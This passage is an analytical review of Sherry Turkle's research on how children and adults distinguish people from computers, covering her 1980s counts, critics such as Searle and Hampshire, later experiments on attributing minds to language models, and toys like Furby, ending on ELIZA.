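# Sherry Turkle on the "romantic reaction" and the line people draw between humans and machines

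## How children of the early 1980s told computers from people

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has studied what people say about themselves when they meet computers since the late 1970s. In *The Second Self*, Turkle (1984) reported that people who met a machine that seemed to reason accepted that it was intelligent, then looked to feeling for what made human beings special. She called this a romantic reaction, after the Romantics, who had valued feeling above a science of pure reason. She first noticed it in children, and the figures she published to support it also come from children.

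Turkle holds a joint Harvard doctorate in sociology and personality psychology and is a licensed clinical psychologist, according to MIT's faculty page *Sherry Turkle*. Before turning to computers, she studied psychoanalysis in France, where Freud's ideas, after long resistance, spread in the late 1960s to people who had never seen an analyst. In 1976, soon after joining MIT, she began to ask a similar question about computing, namely how a technical community's ideas enter the way everyone else thinks about the self. She remembered one day from that period when a psychotherapy patient told her in the morning that he felt like a machine, meaning that he felt empty. At a party that evening, a computer science student said "I'm a machine and I think" after losing patience with an argument over whether machines could think.

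Turkle calls a thing that starts this kind of talk an evocative object, meaning one that provokes people to think about themselves. Her historical example is the Wild Child of Aveyron, a boy who walked out of the French woods in 1800 having apparently grown up without language or society. He gave people a concrete case to argue over, though years of teaching him settled nothing about human nature. She thinks the computer provokes the same kind of thinking because it falls between the usual categories. It is plainly a thing, but it answers people, plays games and wins. Her argument does not depend on whether artificial intelligence succeeds. She asked what happens when people begin to entertain the idea that the mind is a program, and set aside the question of whether it is one.

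Turkle worked as an ethnographer, spending time inside the groups she described and joining in where she could. By 1984 she had interviewed more than 200 children and more than 200 adults. She chose to portray real people at the ends of a range rather than typical ones. Except for the young children with their toys, most of them had lives in which computers played a larger part than in their neighbours' lives. Her portraits therefore show what can happen between a person and a computer but give little evidence of how often it happens, though she reports some counts in an appendix.

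### Movement and the chip

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who began questioning children in the 1920s about which things are alive, thought they worked this out by refining their idea of movement. He described four stages. At first, children count anything active or useful as alive. Next, they count anything that moves. In the third stage, they count only things that move by themselves, which excludes a bicycle but includes a river, because they cannot yet explain what makes the water move. Finally, at about eleven or twelve, they count only animals, or animals and plants.

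The scheme works for many objects. A car seems to move by itself, but a child can treat starting the motor as a kind of push. Children who use the scheme misclassify trees for years, but this causes them no trouble because they can climb a tree without deciding whether it is alive.

Movement was much less useful for deciding whether the computer toys that reached American shops in the late 1970s were alive. Speak and Spell called out words for a child to spell, and Simon flashed coloured lights for a child to repeat, but neither toy moved around. Big Trak, a programmable toy tank, did move, but Ed, aged five, told Turkle it was alive because "it remembers".

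Looking inside a computer toy didn't help children understand it either. A child can follow how the spring in a wind-up car or the gears on a bicycle work, but children who broke open a computer toy found only a chip or two, some wire and the batteries. Some suddenly became interested in Turkle's tape recorder and explained to her how its wheels pulled the tape. Others said the batteries made the toy work and had nothing to add. They could say more when they talked about the machine as if it had a mind, describing what it knew and what it was trying to do. Tessa, nine, had seen the chips in her computer and said their size was unimportant: "it only matters how much it can remember."

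### Whether Merlin cheats

Merlin was a hand-held toy that played tic-tac-toe. Its program usually followed the best strategy, which guarantees at least a draw, but occasionally made a mistake. A child could therefore discover a winning trick, try it again and fail.

Robert, seven, was playing with an electronic toy called Merlin on a beach where Turkle was visiting his play group. He called it a cheating machine, argued that anything that cheats is alive, and threw it into the sand. Craig, six, and Greg, eight, rescued the toy and corrected him. Greg said Merlin was smart enough to make the right noises but did not know whether it had won or lost, or even that it was cheating. Jenny, six, told Greg that Merlin therefore could not cheat at all, because "knowing is part of cheating."

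Robert thought the toy Merlin was alive and Craig thought it was not, but both argued from what they thought it knew, and nobody in the quarrel brought up whether it moved. Turkle calls reasons based on what a toy knows psychological. She claims that the computer changed the kind of reasons children gave, whichever side they took.

Twenty-five children in Turkle's structured study brought up cheating unprompted, and their reasoning about it differed with age. Among those aged four to six, 67% gave physical reasons. Megan, five, said Merlin could not cheat because it had no hands. When a six-year-old boy made the same argument about eyes, a classmate replied that Merlin had tiny ones you couldn't see. At seven and eight, 33% still gave physical reasons, while 50% talked about behaviour, for example that Merlin might quickly press a button while its opponent was out of the room. Among those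 nine and older, 80% talked about states of mind. Jeff, ten, said that if low batteries made Merlin take two turns in a row, it would not be cheating because it would not know.

Most of the youngest children said the toy did not cheat, the middle group split, and the oldest, like the youngest, said it did not, but for a different reason. Recording only yes or no would have missed this change in reasoning. With 25 children across three age groups, each percentage is based on only a handful of them.

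### The 88 children

The structured study included 88 children aged four to fourteen, only two of them over twelve. To get them talking, Turkle had them draw something alive and something not alive, sort picture cards (the sun, a cloud, a dog, an alarm clock, a telephone, Superman) into two piles, and play with ordinary toys and four computer toys while she watched. She then classified the reasons they gave. Physical reasons were based on movement or another physical action, such as saying that a kettle is alive because it boils. Psychological reasons were based on intention, will, emotion or intellect. She counted each child once under every kind of reason the child used, so the percentages need not add up to 100.

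| Objects and ages | Physical reasons | Psychological reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects, all 88 children | 68% | 11% |
| Ordinary objects, aged eight or under | 85% | 15% |
| Ordinary objects, over eight | 30% | 4% |
| Computational objects, all 88 children | 17% | 67% |
| Computational objects, aged eight or under | 16% | 62% |
| Computational objects, over eight | 19% | 78% |

The same children in the same study showed a large reversal between ordinary and computational objects, so they had not simply picked up a habit of talking about everything in psychological terms.

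The rise with age, from 62% to 78%, could well be due to chance. Turkle does not print the sizes of the two age groups, but her percentages fit 61 younger children and 27 older ones, which makes the comparison 38 of 61 against 21 of 27. The table does support the claim that psychological talk about computers persisted with age, while talk about ordinary objects shifted from physical terms to biological ones, such as breathing and growing. Children treat Piaget's rolling stones differently from computers. A small child who says a stone wants to reach the bottom of the hill drops the idea on learning about gravity, and rarely offers the stone's wishes as proof that it is alive.

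Experience made a bigger difference. Of the 88 children, 63 had never handled a computer or a computer toy, and 57% of them gave psychological reasons when they discussed whether such objects were alive. Among the 25 who had a toy at home or had worked with a computer for a term at school, the figure was 92%. The two groups hardly differed on ordinary objects (11% and 12%). The experienced children may have been older, but Turkle does not break the results down by age and experience together.

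### Feelings as the dividing line

Of the 88 children, 32 volunteered an opinion on how computers differ from people. Turkle reports that 20% of those aged eight or under named feelings, compared with 88% of those over eight. She again gives no group sizes, but the only split of 32 that fits both percentages is 3 of 15 younger children and 15 of 17 older ones.

Most of the younger children distinguished computers from people by their materials or origins. They said that computers are made of wire and people of bones and blood, or that computers come from factories and people from God. Many of them were willing to say that a toy had feelings. Marilyn, seven, heard the toy Merlin's winning noise and concluded that it was happy, and other small children offered such feelings as proof that a toy was alive. The older children instead used feelings to distinguish people from computers, which they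 said were smart but had no emotions. Katy, eleven, who had programmed for a year, thought people could make a computer intelligent by finding out how people think and putting that in, but that this wouldn't work for feelings because everybody's are different.

Turkle explains the change by arguing that people define themselves against what she calls their nearest neighbours. Compared with a dog or a cat, a person stands out for speech and reason. Reason no longer sets a person apart from a computer that plays chess, so the child points to whatever the machine lacks. People come to see themselves as what she calls emotional machines, which think as computers do but also feel. David, a twelve-year-old programmer, expected that computers as smart as people would take over many of the jobs. He thought people would still run the restaurants, taste the food, love each other and have families,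 and he guessed they would "still be the only ones who go to church".

### How much the counts can bear

The gap between 3 of 15 and 15 of 17 is unlikely to be due to luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a probability of about one in 5,000 that chance alone would produce a gap this large. But one child more or less moves the older group's figure by six points, so the 88% is not a precise rate. A more serious problem is that these 32 children selected themselves. The other 56 offered no opinion, and those who did may have been more talkative or may have already thought about the question. Some children who mentioned feeling also said that computers are not self-aware, or that people program them.

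Turkle's conclusion also goes beyond what the children said. A child who says that computers, unlike people, have no feelings may not think feeling is the most important thing about being a person, and the counts do not show whether the children thought so. Turkle gives no figures for the earlier half of the contrast, in which children compared themselves with their pets and decided that reason was what set them apart. She cites work on how children form categories, but reports no interviews of her own in which children compared people with animals.

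The children came from day-care centres, play groups and mostly urban public schools. Turkle describes them as middle-class and racially and ethnically mixed, and acknowledges that their sophistication may make them a special population. She does not report having anyone else check how she classified their answers. She also concedes that children in those years were learning to talk about psychology from parents, teachers, therapists and television soap operas, so the computer's influence is hard to isolate. The contrast between ordinary and computational objects partly addresses this problem, since soap operas alone would not make a child reason differently about a cloud and Merlin.

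The age given for any one child in the book is also too unreliable to support a conclusion. In *Computers and the Human Spirit*, Turkle (2004) attributed a remark almost identical to David's to a ten-year-old who was talking about robots. She changed details where necessary to disguise the people she interviewed, which may explain the discrepancy.

Turkle herself raised the objection most relevant to her later work, that her findings might reflect the toys' novelty. She did the research in the first five years after the toys appeared, when they were new to the children and everyone around them. Critics of Piaget had argued that children call odd things alive only because unfamiliar objects confuse their use of words, and she allowed that she might have caught a first reaction at its clearest. In reply, she distinguished an individual child's familiarity with the machine from a whole culture's.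 If strangeness to the child produced the psychological talk, that talk should fade as the child gets used to the machine, but the rise from 57% to 92% went in the opposite direction. A culture familiar with computers, however, supplies ready-made answers such as "it's just a machine", which children can repeat without thinking, and her data could not test for that. She guessed that the direct question would lose its interest while the computer continued to prompt children to think about minds in subtler ways.

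Later work with robots gives Turkle some support. In *Between living and nonliving*, four- and five-year-olds denied that humanoid robots had biological properties but granted them psychological ones, and judged them alive for that reason. The ready-made answer also appears in *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*. Five-year-olds mostly said no when asked whether ordinary artifacts or a simple robot could think, feel or talk or were alive, though their answers about a humanoid robot were no better than chance. Neither result repeats Turkle's study, because robots have faces or bodies that Merlin lacked. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, raises a possibility that her two kinds of familiarity leave out. Children who grow up with talking devices may come to hold a different idea of what is uniquely human. If so, they might not draw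 the line at feeling, where it was drawn in 1984.

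## The romantic reaction, 1984 to 1991

Many of the adults Turkle interviewed responded as the older children had. They were willing to believe that a computer might reason without limit, and then looked for the essence of a person in something the computer lacked. One eighteen-year-old said that emotion was people's "saving grace". She said a machine might do something like thinking, "but it can't love anybody." Turkle explained this response in the last chapter of *The Second Self* and again in a 1991 essay.

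### From rational animal to emotional machine

Turkle saw the computer as the latest in a series of blows to human pride. After each earlier blow, people came to accept the new idea but found something else that made them special. When Copernicus showed that the earth was not the centre of the universe, they put the human mind at the centre instead. When Darwin showed that they were related to animals, they decided they were the crown of evolution. Freud argued that early experience determines even our choices in love and work, and his successors gave more weight to an ego that could act on its own.

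Turkle thought the computer threatened the self more relentlessly than Freud did. People could soften Freud's idea from "I am my unconscious" to "I am influenced by my unconscious". A model of the mind as many processes running at once seems to leave nobody in charge, and it has the authority of science.

The reaction begins when the computer leads people to picture the mind as a program. They find that this picture fits part of what they do, and start to explain more of their behaviour as information processing. The more they do this, the more they feel a need to set apart a core that is "beyond information". Some of the people Turkle studied alternated between the two views, while others held both at once.

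Turkle named the reaction after the Romantics. Newton's physics had encouraged a clockwork picture of human nature, with reason as its distinguishing mark, and the Romantics replied that the heart was more human than the mind. They rejected science, as did the counterculture of the 1960s, whereas Turkle was describing people who had computers and accepted them. The difference arises because people only need to look for a part of the mind that isn't a program if they think the mind is something like one. Turkle also thought the computer made it respectable to value emotion and intuition among people who had been uneasy with those values when they came with Eastern religion and hostility to science.

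Turkle's clearest example is David, the twelve-year-old programmer. He reserved restaurants, families and churches for people, and Turkle took these to stand for sensual, affectionate, domestic and spiritual life. People had once seen themselves as Aristotle's rational animals, but now they saw themselves as emotional machines. Turkle considered that idea self-contradictory and hard to live with, because people had no way to reconcile being emotional with being machines.

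Few adults found David's answer sufficient. They did not want to concede all of reason to the computer, so most of them divided it and conceded only the part that a program could reproduce. One student told Turkle about a "technology self" and a "feelings self", and another described herself as part machine and part animal. People who said they were comfortable with the idea of mind as machine often agreed that simulated thinking is thinking, but not that simulated feeling is feeling.

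There is some reason to treat simulated thinking and simulated feeling differently. A computer that simulates adding two numbers really produces their sum, whereas a program that imitates love may not love anyone. But this defence works only if thinking consists of getting the right results, which is far from obvious.

### Chess, a shared glance and the Chinese room

Turkle discussed three thinkers who had tried to say what a computer lacks, and each drew the line in a different place.

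The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew the line between humans and machines at performance. By Turkle's account, he insisted in the early 1960s that a computer could not beat him at chess, because chess takes intuition and experience, a "knowing how" that differs from "knowing that". After a program beat him, he said that real chess was the kind computers could not play. A definition like that has to change each time engineers build a program that meets it. Programs have since crossed such lines even in emotional conversation. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI was better than people at building closeness, but only when it was labelled as human.

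Alex, thirteen, had a better defence than Dreyfus. He played a chess computer called Boris every day, and always lost when he asked it to play its best game. He admitted that Boris won but thought it won like a cheat, since between moves it could in effect "read all the chess books in the world". Alex thought honest chess was played within human limits, and that the great masters added a "spark" to what they had memorised. Losing to Boris can't refute his complaint about cheating, because the complaint is about how the player wins. His claim about the spark is easier to refute, because it is about what a machine can't do.

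The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum feared that computing would narrow people's view of themselves. He drew the line between humans and machines at what nobody can put into code, such as the wordless glance that a mother and father share over the bed of their sleeping child. Turkle found the same idea among people far more sympathetic to artificial intelligence than he was, and among people with no interest in theory.

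This line wrongly assumes that a machine can do only what somebody has written down as rules. In 1991 Turkle could still write that there was no algorithm for recognising a face in a crowd. Neural networks now recognise faces by learning from examples, without anyone having to state the rule. Much of what people know but cannot put into words is therefore another matter of performance. The parents' glance is a stronger example, but mainly because it matters that they are the child's parents, which has little to do with code.

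The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer's answers, however good, cannot prove that it understands. He imagined himself locked in a room with stacks of cards and rules for matching Chinese characters, which he cannot read, with other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass out correct answers without understanding a word. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. The usual reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man inside does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese. He held that thought is a product of human biology, specifically of the brain.

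Engineers cannot make this line obsolete by building a better program. For the same reason, nothing a program does could count as evidence against it, and the story of the room does not explain why neurons can produce understanding when cards cannot. Searle's argument also undercuts the compromise many adults had reached, because he denied that simulated thinking is thinking.

Turkle was more interested in why Searle's argument appealed to people. She thought a man shuffling cards seemed so unlike their own experience of thinking that they felt a shock of "nonrecognition". When they said Searle had done "something important", they were also using him to defend their existing commitments to a self with a centre, to the real over the simulated, and to human uniqueness. This may explain his following, but it doesn't affect whether he was right.

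### Birth, loss and death

Searle used "biology" to mean neurons and the chemistry between them. Turkle gave the word a more personal meaning in *The Second Self*. People are born to mothers, depend on their parents, grow, develop sexually, become parents themselves and die. They learn that they and the people they love will die. She wrote that "it is our mortality that impels us to search for transcendence", in religion, history, art and relationships. She argued that a being without a mother, a vulnerable childhood, sexuality or anticipation of death would be alien to us, even if we are machines ourselves. She repeated the passage almost word for word in 1991, and her later argument that machines have no stake in human life grew out of it.

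Turkle attributed this personal view of biology to "most people", but she quoted nobody expressing it, and it reads as her own. In the remarks she printed, the children had talked about love and food and the eighteen-year-old about emotion, but none of them mentioned death.

Her version has an advantage over lines based on performance, since a computer that wins at chess still has not had a childhood. She also explains more fully than Searle why the difference would matter to anyone. But some items on her list distinguish people better than others. Many people never become parents and are no less human for it. Dogs are also born, are nurtured and die, so most of the cycle separates people from computers but not from animals. Knowing in advance that one will die is the item most likely to separate people from both, and that knowledge depends partly on thought.

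Turkle applied her diagnosis to herself too. Right after the passage on the life cycle, she wrote that there was something familiar in all these reassertions of an essential humanity, and that the response was romantic.

### What is wrong with the split

Turkle's main criticism of the reaction was that it separates thought from feeling. Someone who says that computers think as people do and merely lack emotion has already accepted a poor account of human thinking, one that reduces thought to logical process and treats feeling as visceral, with no intelligence in it. Turkle, trained in psychoanalysis, took from Freud the view that the two always work together. An analyst looks for the passion in a mathematician's theorem and for the reasoning in a primitive fantasy. She borrowed T. S. Eliot's phrase "dissociation of sensibility" for this separation, which she thought the Romantics had made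 in reaction to science and people were making again in reaction to the computer.

Turkle approved of the romantic reaction's attention to love, the body and human connection, which a purely computational psychology neglected. But she objected that people protected feeling by giving up any claim that human thought is different from a computer's.

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who responded to Turkle and the computer scientist Terry Winograd in the same 1991 volume, took this further. He thought the obvious difference was that people have bodies. He argued that calculation and orderly memory are only two powers that people have abstracted from a huge mixture, so a machine that improves only at those becomes in some respects less like a person. He wrote that when he heard computers were regularly beating grandmasters, he would know they had become even less human. He listed dancing, mimicry,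 laughter at the wrong moment and old-fashioned greed among the things machines lack, and credited the greed example to one of Turkle's twelve-year-olds.

Hampshire also distrusted the word "feeling", which he called a hopeless abstraction when philosophers set it against reason. He saw no good argument for ranking the powers of the mind, and he thought the ranking that puts pure reason near the top and animal nature lower down was a flattering fiction modelled on the social order. His best example was memory. Blurred memories are a defect in a computer, but a person's memories blur and mix like a compost heap, and we call the heap imagination when it is rich enough.

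His argument explains why winning at chess need not make a machine more like us. It is weaker when applied to minds in general, because something very unlike a person could still understand what it reads. A program that people find good at emotional conversation is also harder to dismiss as calculation and memory than the chess computers he had in mind.

### Experiments with adults

Turkle supported her account of adults with quotations. She used words such as "widespread" and "many" but gave no counts. Psychologists have since measured which mental abilities people attribute to machines, and whether thinking about machines changes what people call essential to being human.

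In an influential 2007 study of the first question, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people judge the minds of 13 characters, including a robot. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a paper on how people feel about eating a gelatin robot, describes the study. The judgments fell along two dimensions, agency (self-control and morality) and experience (hunger, fear, pain and joy). People rated the robot below adult humans on both, and the gap was particularly large for experience.

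People still rank chatbots higher for thinking than for feeling. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, surveyed 529 people, who rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though below adults. They rated it below everything except robots for experience. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

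They also rated AI systems low on agency, and overall placed them somewhere between inanimate objects and ants. This only appears to contradict Stone's result, because agency here meant abilities such as planning and acting, while Stone measured thinking. Stone's measure is closer to Turkle's claim, since her interviewees had conceded that computers could reason.

How someone presents the machine may make some difference. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools or companions* found that people who watched short videos portraying language models as companions credited them with more mental abilities. Stone tried something similar with news stories and found no effect. The people who watched the videos tended to grant the models abilities of the mind most readily, then those of the heart, and those of the body least.

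A person can deny that a machine feels without believing that feeling is what matters most about being human. Santoro and Monin, at Stanford, tested for that second belief in a 2023 paper. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they began with 20 human attributes. People share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten are distinctively human, such as feeling love, having beliefs and having a sense of humour. A survey of about 200 people confirmed the division. Around 800 others then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human.

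Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin found this rise repeatedly across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, and named it the AI Effect. In one experiment, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce it. The researchers had also expected people to rate the shared attributes as less essential, but people did not.

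This supports Turkle's claim that people respond to a capable machine by stressing what it lacks. It gives less support to the idea that emotion takes over from reason, since logic did not become less important. The result is not specific to feeling, because the distinctive list also included culture, belief and morality. The study took place in the months before ChatGPT made such programs familiar, so the effect may be different now.

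The 2025 paper *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* found almost the reverse in three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, and 80 read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). Those who had read about capable robots gave an average rating of 4.65, compared with 5.01 among those who had read nothing (a difference of 0.46 standard deviations) and 5.20 among those who had read about primitive robots (0.59 standard deviations). These are moderate effects.

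A second experiment, with 350 people, compared capable robots with primitive ones and found a drop of about the same size. Ratings for emotion, desire and other kinds of experience did not change. In the third experiment, 330 people read either that robots' agency was like humans' or that it was fundamentally different. The drop was about half as large, at roughly 0.24 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant.

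This appears to be the decline in reason's importance that Santoro and Monin did not find. The researchers suggest that the earlier work used abilities people had long shared with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds, whose importance could not fall much further. That explanation fits only part of the earlier list, which also included language and logic.

The rating scale may be a bigger problem. It had humans at one end and robots at the other, so someone who learned that ChatGPT communicates well could move their rating towards the robot end because communication now seemed essential to robots, without thinking it any less essential to people.

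*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) challenges Turkle more directly. The researchers questioned participants before and after showing them responses written by language models. Afterwards, participants rated their own agency and experience more highly but thought both were less uniquely human. On Turkle's account, feeling should have come to seem more exclusively human, if it changed at all. These results may differ because the participants saw what a program wrote, whereas those who showed the AI Effect had mostly read about what AI could do. Someone could also think that a machine might share in feeling and still consider feeling essential to being a person.

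People may also differ in how firmly they treat feeling as the line between humans and machines. In the 2025 dissertation *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that loneliness predicted how much feeling people attributed to language models, but not how much agency. The link between loneliness and attributed feeling depended on people's earlier exposure to the models.

The experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization* suggest that a machine's apparent emotions can reverse the reaction. PsyPost describes one comparison between a robot that danced and one that did parkour. When a machine seemed to have social and emotional abilities, people credited it with a more humanlike mind and lowered their judgments of actual people towards the machine's level. People set themselves apart from the machine, as Turkle described, when it had abilities incompatible with being human.

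## Machines that seemed to feel, late 1980s to 2006

The romantic reaction was a response to computers that followed written rules and showed no sign of emotion, which let people claim spontaneity and feeling as their own. But in the 1980s, researchers returned to building programs that learn from examples, and by the end of the 1990s toy companies were selling machines that seemed to need care.

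### Machines that learn

In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems by questioning specialists, such as doctors, and turning their methods into rules for a program to apply. Turkle contrasted these programs with the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine from the late 1950s whose parts "vote".

A perceptron can be trained to detect whether a picture contains the letter A. Each part checks one small patch of the picture for a feature, such as a slanting line, and sends a signal if it finds one. The machine multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results and reports an A if the total passes a threshold. A trainer marks its mistakes. If it missed an A, the machine raises the weights of the parts that sent signals, and if it reported an A that wasn't there, it lowers them. After many pictures the useful parts have the largest weights, though nobody has written a rule about what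 an A looks like. If a few parts break, the others still send signals, so the machine gets somewhat worse but keeps working. Brains often respond to damage in the same way, and Turkle thought this resemblance was decisive for the researchers who revived the approach and called it connectionism.

One of their best-known programs, Terrence Sejnowski's NETtalk, learned to read aloud by practising on a thousand-word transcript of a child's conversation. At first it wailed, then it produced nonsense with roughly the rhythm of English. Popular accounts emphasized the suspense of leaving such a program to run without knowing what it would do.

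Turkle grouped these neural networks with the "society of mind", a theory by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT in which thought comes from the conflicts and compromises of many simple agents. She called both emergent AI, because the behaviour emerges from interacting parts. She also called them romantic machines, because they were unpredictable, they resembled living things and nobody could say exactly what went on inside them. People had been claiming these same qualities for themselves in response to older computers. Turkle thought the researchers were part of the romantic reaction too, since they were also rebelling against rules. Her comment was about why the work appealed to people, not about the mathematics.

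People had long dismissed thinking machines by saying that a computer only does what you tell it to do, the popular form of a remark Ada Lovelace made when she wrote in 1842 about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. People, by contrast, learn and grow, but a perceptron also learns. Its programmer writes the procedure for adjusting the weights, so in that sense the machine still does what it is told. But the programmer can't tell from the procedure what the machine will end up doing, and the remark had been reassuring because it suggested that programmers would know.

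Some critics of AI softened their views. Dreyfus, who had attacked rule-based AI for decades, thought neural networks might show that people act intelligently without a theory of the world in their heads. Searle's story of the man shuffling cards also lost some of its appeal, because nothing in a network is as obviously unlike a mind as the man and his cards. But his argument was no weaker, since a network running on a computer is still a program.

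Winograd objected that Minsky's agents begin as simple routines for stacking and knocking down toy blocks, and a few pages later are politely asking each other to wait. He called this a sleight of hand. Danny Hillis, who designed a computer with many processors working at once, said emergence was popular because it seemed to let people build intelligence without first understanding it. He added that for anyone afraid of mechanistic explanations, not knowing how the parts produce the behaviour provides "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

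### From "not me" to "like me"

In 1991 Turkle predicted that romantic machines might have the effect that critics had feared from rational ones, which was to persuade people that they themselves were cold mechanisms. When people were told that they were a bundle of programs, they had instead answered "not me". In Turkle's interviews of the late 1970s and early 1980s, they often cited Minsky's description of the mind as a "meat machine" with irritation, or even disgust. Turkle came to think that they disliked the particular kind of machine they were imagining. A bundle of neuron-like agents sounded much more like what they already believed about the brain, and the agents' disagreements matched their experience of being in two minds about something.

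Rule-based AI had left feeling out. Turkle worried that emergent AI might put it back in a reduced form, and that people would accept this. Her example was Minsky's treatment of the Oedipus complex, Freud's account of a child's desire for one parent and rivalry with the other. Minsky suggested that a child who builds an identity by copying an adult would be confused by two dissimilar adults, so a mechanism removes one of them. This turns a story about jealousy and murderous anger into one about avoiding confusion.

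Turkle returned to the prediction in *Life on the Screen* (1995), a book mainly about identity on the internet. Elon University reproduces passages from the book in its database of predictions from the period. In one, she wrote in the past tense that the "not-me response turned into a like-me response". In another, she compared the language of biology to a Trojan horse that carries an idea into unfriendly territory. Once researchers described their machines in terms of neurons, it became harder to argue that the human mind was a special case.

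The book describes people becoming more practical about computers and less concerned with resisting them. When Turkle asked about computer psychotherapy, people often defended it by describing therapy as a chance to vent, according to an extract held by Elon University. If that is all therapy is, it hardly matters whether the listener understands. Turkle thought therapy had to offer more than a safe place to vent, and she cited as evidence MUDs, text-based online worlds where people could talk freely with one another.

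She saw a similar attitude in Tim, thirteen, whom she describes in *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?* Tim was playing SimLife, a computer game about running an ecosystem, when the game displayed a message that something was eating his "orgot". He did not know what an orgot was and told Turkle she did not need to know either. When his sea urchins died out, he could not say why and did not mind. Turkle calls this taking things at "interface value".

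These examples show that some people had stopped asking what was inside the machine. They are weaker evidence that people had begun to see themselves as machines, because someone can confide in a program without concluding that they are a machine. Turkle gives no counts of "not me" and "like me" answers. In later experiments on language models, which are neural networks, the results of Jacobs and colleagues fit Turkle's prediction, while Santoro and Monin's AI Effect runs against it. Neither experiment compared a machine that people pictured as a set of rules with one they pictured as a brain, so her explanation for the change remains untested.

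### Alive, but only in the computer

In a later chapter quoted by Elon University, Turkle also wrote that people had grown used to granting computers some intelligence, and that the argument over what separates people from machines had moved to the question of life.

In her 2004 epilogue to *The Second Self*, Turkle described three stages in how children judged whether computational objects were alive. These stages followed the history of toys, unlike Piaget's, which every child was supposed to pass through. Children who met Merlin and the other toys of the late 1970s and early 1980s judged them by whether they could think. From the early 1990s, children who met simulated creatures used shifting mixtures of criteria. When toys that asked for care appeared, children judged them by the relationship they had with the toy.

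The creatures of the second stage reproduced and evolved. The biologist Thomas Ray's program Tierra began in 1990 with a single digital organism, a string of eighty instructions that copied itself. Organisms competed for the computer's processing time, so shorter ones, which copied themselves faster, did better. Some descendants became parasites that used larger organisms to reproduce, and some hosts developed immunity. Ray considered the system alive. SimLife brought similar ideas to children, who could mutate plants and animals and watch the results.

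In *Cyborg Babies and Cy-Dough-Plasm*, Turkle lists what children told her about these programs and about small mobile robots. Children said the creatures in SimLife were almost alive, would be alive if they could speak, or were alive because they had babies. One eleven-year-old thought they were not alive because the babies had no real parents, and said, "It's just numbers". Robbie, ten, who had just got a modem, thought they were a little alive and would be more so if they could escape to America Online. Children were again treating movement as a sign of life, but it was now movement between computers, and they tended to assume that the creatures wanted to get out.

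A child could also switch explanations in mid-sentence. Sara, a fifth-grader, had built a Lego machine with a touch sensor and was working out whether it would make a sound when the sensor was pressed. She said it depended on whether the machine wanted to tell them, then on whether they wanted it to, then on whether they told it to. Turkle compared such children to tinkerers who use whatever theory is at hand. She thought they were more comfortable doing this than adults, who had grown up expecting one theory to explain everything.

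Sara is good evidence that one child can hold several views of one machine. It is harder to tell whether this mixing was new. Turkle's list combines remarks about robots, Tierra and SimLife, so some of its variety comes from differences between the objects. Her 88 children in the early 1980s could also give more than one kind of reason, and she published no similar count for the 1990s.

### A Furby kind of alive

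Turkle uses the term "relational artifact" for a machine that presents itself as having feelings and needs, and as ready for a relationship. The Tamagotchi, a creature on a tiny screen inside a plastic egg, was the first to reach American shops and became a craze in 1997. Owners had to feed, clean and amuse it, and nurse it when it was sick, or it died. They could not pause it, so when schools banned Tamagotchis, children asked their parents to look after the toys at work. American models had a reset button, but children still felt that a death was their own failure.

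The Furby, a furry owl-like robot, followed in 1998. It spoke its own language at first and gradually switched to English, which made it seem to learn from the child, though its makers had programmed the change in advance. My Real Baby, a doll that the toy company Hasbro launched in 2000, had a face that moved under artificial skin. Bouncing it made it happier if it was already happy and grumpier if it was grumpy. Turkle concluded that people became attached to a machine most reliably when they were asked to look after it and saw it thrive.

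Turkle asked children whether their Furbies were alive. In the epilogue, she reports that they answered by describing their attachment to the toy and how they imagined it felt about them. A nine-year-old thought her Furby was alive because she liked to take care of it, then added, "It's a Furby kind of alive, not an animal kind of alive." Turkle uses the remark as her main example of the third stage and asks whether children will one day speak of a robot kind of love.

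*Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?* (2004) gives a fuller version of what appears to be the same answer, and it makes the case less clear. Turkle attributes the answer to Jen, nine, who first says that she likes to take care of the Furby. Jen then says that it doesn't need to eat, so it is "as alive as you can be if you don't eat". She thinks it is more alive than an owl because it knows more and can talk, but that it is not an animal because it needs batteries. The phrase "a Furby kind of alive" does not appear. Jen's relationship with the Furby is one of several reasons she gives, and the others are about what it can do and what it is made of. Ron, six, thinks a Furby might want to hug him, but also that anything so smart should have arms. These answers resemble the mixed criteria of Turkle's second stage, with affection added.

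Katherine, five, comes closest to judging how alive a toy is solely by her relationship with it. She thought her Furby was more alive than a Tamagotchi because it liked to sleep with her. In the epilogue, Turkle attributes almost the same remark to a six-year-old boy, so the ages she reports are no more reliable here than in her earlier work.

### From ELIZA to Paro

Adults had shown signs of such attachment long before. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. If someone typed that their mother was making them angry, it might ask for more about their family. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find that students who knew it was a program still wanted to talk to it, and to be alone with it. The term "Eliza effect" now describes people's readiness to treat a program as though it understood more than it does.

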